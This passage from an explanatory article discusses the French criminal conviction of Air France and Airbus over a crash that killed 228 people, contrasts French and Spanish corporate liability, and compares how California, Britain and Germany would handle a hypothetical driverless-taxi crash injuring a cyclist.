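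The court was right to treat the pilots' actions as both a cause and a consequence. The word "solely" is harder to defend, because the official investigation listed pilot error among several factors, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely.

Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, a combined total of just under €2,000 for each of the 228 people who died. French law caps a company's fine at five times that for an individual, however large the company, so the punishment lies mostly in the damage to its reputation. In September 2026 another Paris court imposed the same maximum on the Spanish airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash in the Sahel, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026).

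According to WTOP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Air France and Airbus said they would appeal against the ruling, so the conviction isn't final. The father in the title, who lost his son, wanted the executives of the time to go to prison.

The two appeals differ partly because the judges saw causation differently and partly because Spanish and French law differ. Spain does not hold companies criminally liable for negligent homicide, so prosecutors there had to prosecute individuals. French law allows companies to be prosecuted too, and when the causal link is indirect, it requires a more serious fault from an individual than from a company, which makes the company easier to convict. The French approach would be much more useful to prosecutors in a case involving a driverless car, where there is no driver to charge.

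### One crash under three sets of rules

Suppose that in 2028 an empty driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist. She breaks her leg, and her lost earnings and medical costs total €200,000. One company built the software and runs the fleet. An update two weeks earlier had made its cars underestimate cyclists' speed, but the company did not know this and had hidden nothing. The table assumes that Britain's Act is fully in operation and that Germany applies the new directive to this car.

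| | California | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist | The company or its insurer, if she proves negligence or a defect | The insurer, once she shows that the car caused the crash while driving itself | The company as keeper, through its insurer, without proof of fault or defect |
| Who is punished | Probably nobody; the company may receive a notice without a fine | Possibly the company, through a regulatory fine | Possibly an employee, if a prosecutor proves carelessness; the company can receive only an administrative fine |
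| Who must fix the fault | The company, through a federal recall; the DMV can limit its permit meanwhile | The company, under an order from the regulator | The company; the federal vehicle authority can suspend its approval |

The cyclist would find it hardest to win her case in California, although the company would probably settle a claim of this size to avoid handing over its test results. She could also receive much more money there, because a jury could add punitive damages if she proved with clear and convincing evidence that managers had known of the fault and consciously ignored the danger. Britain allows punitive damages only in rare cases, and Germany does not award them.

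Her own conduct would count in all three places. If she had been riding without lights and bore 20 percent of the fault, she would receive about €160,000.

The result changes more if the same software was sold as driver assistance and a man in the driver's seat was reading his messages. In Britain he would have no immunity, and in all three places the police would investigate him first. The cyclist could claim against him or his insurer without mentioning the update. The company might then hear of the crash only as a case of careless driving, and the fault would remain in every car that had received the update.
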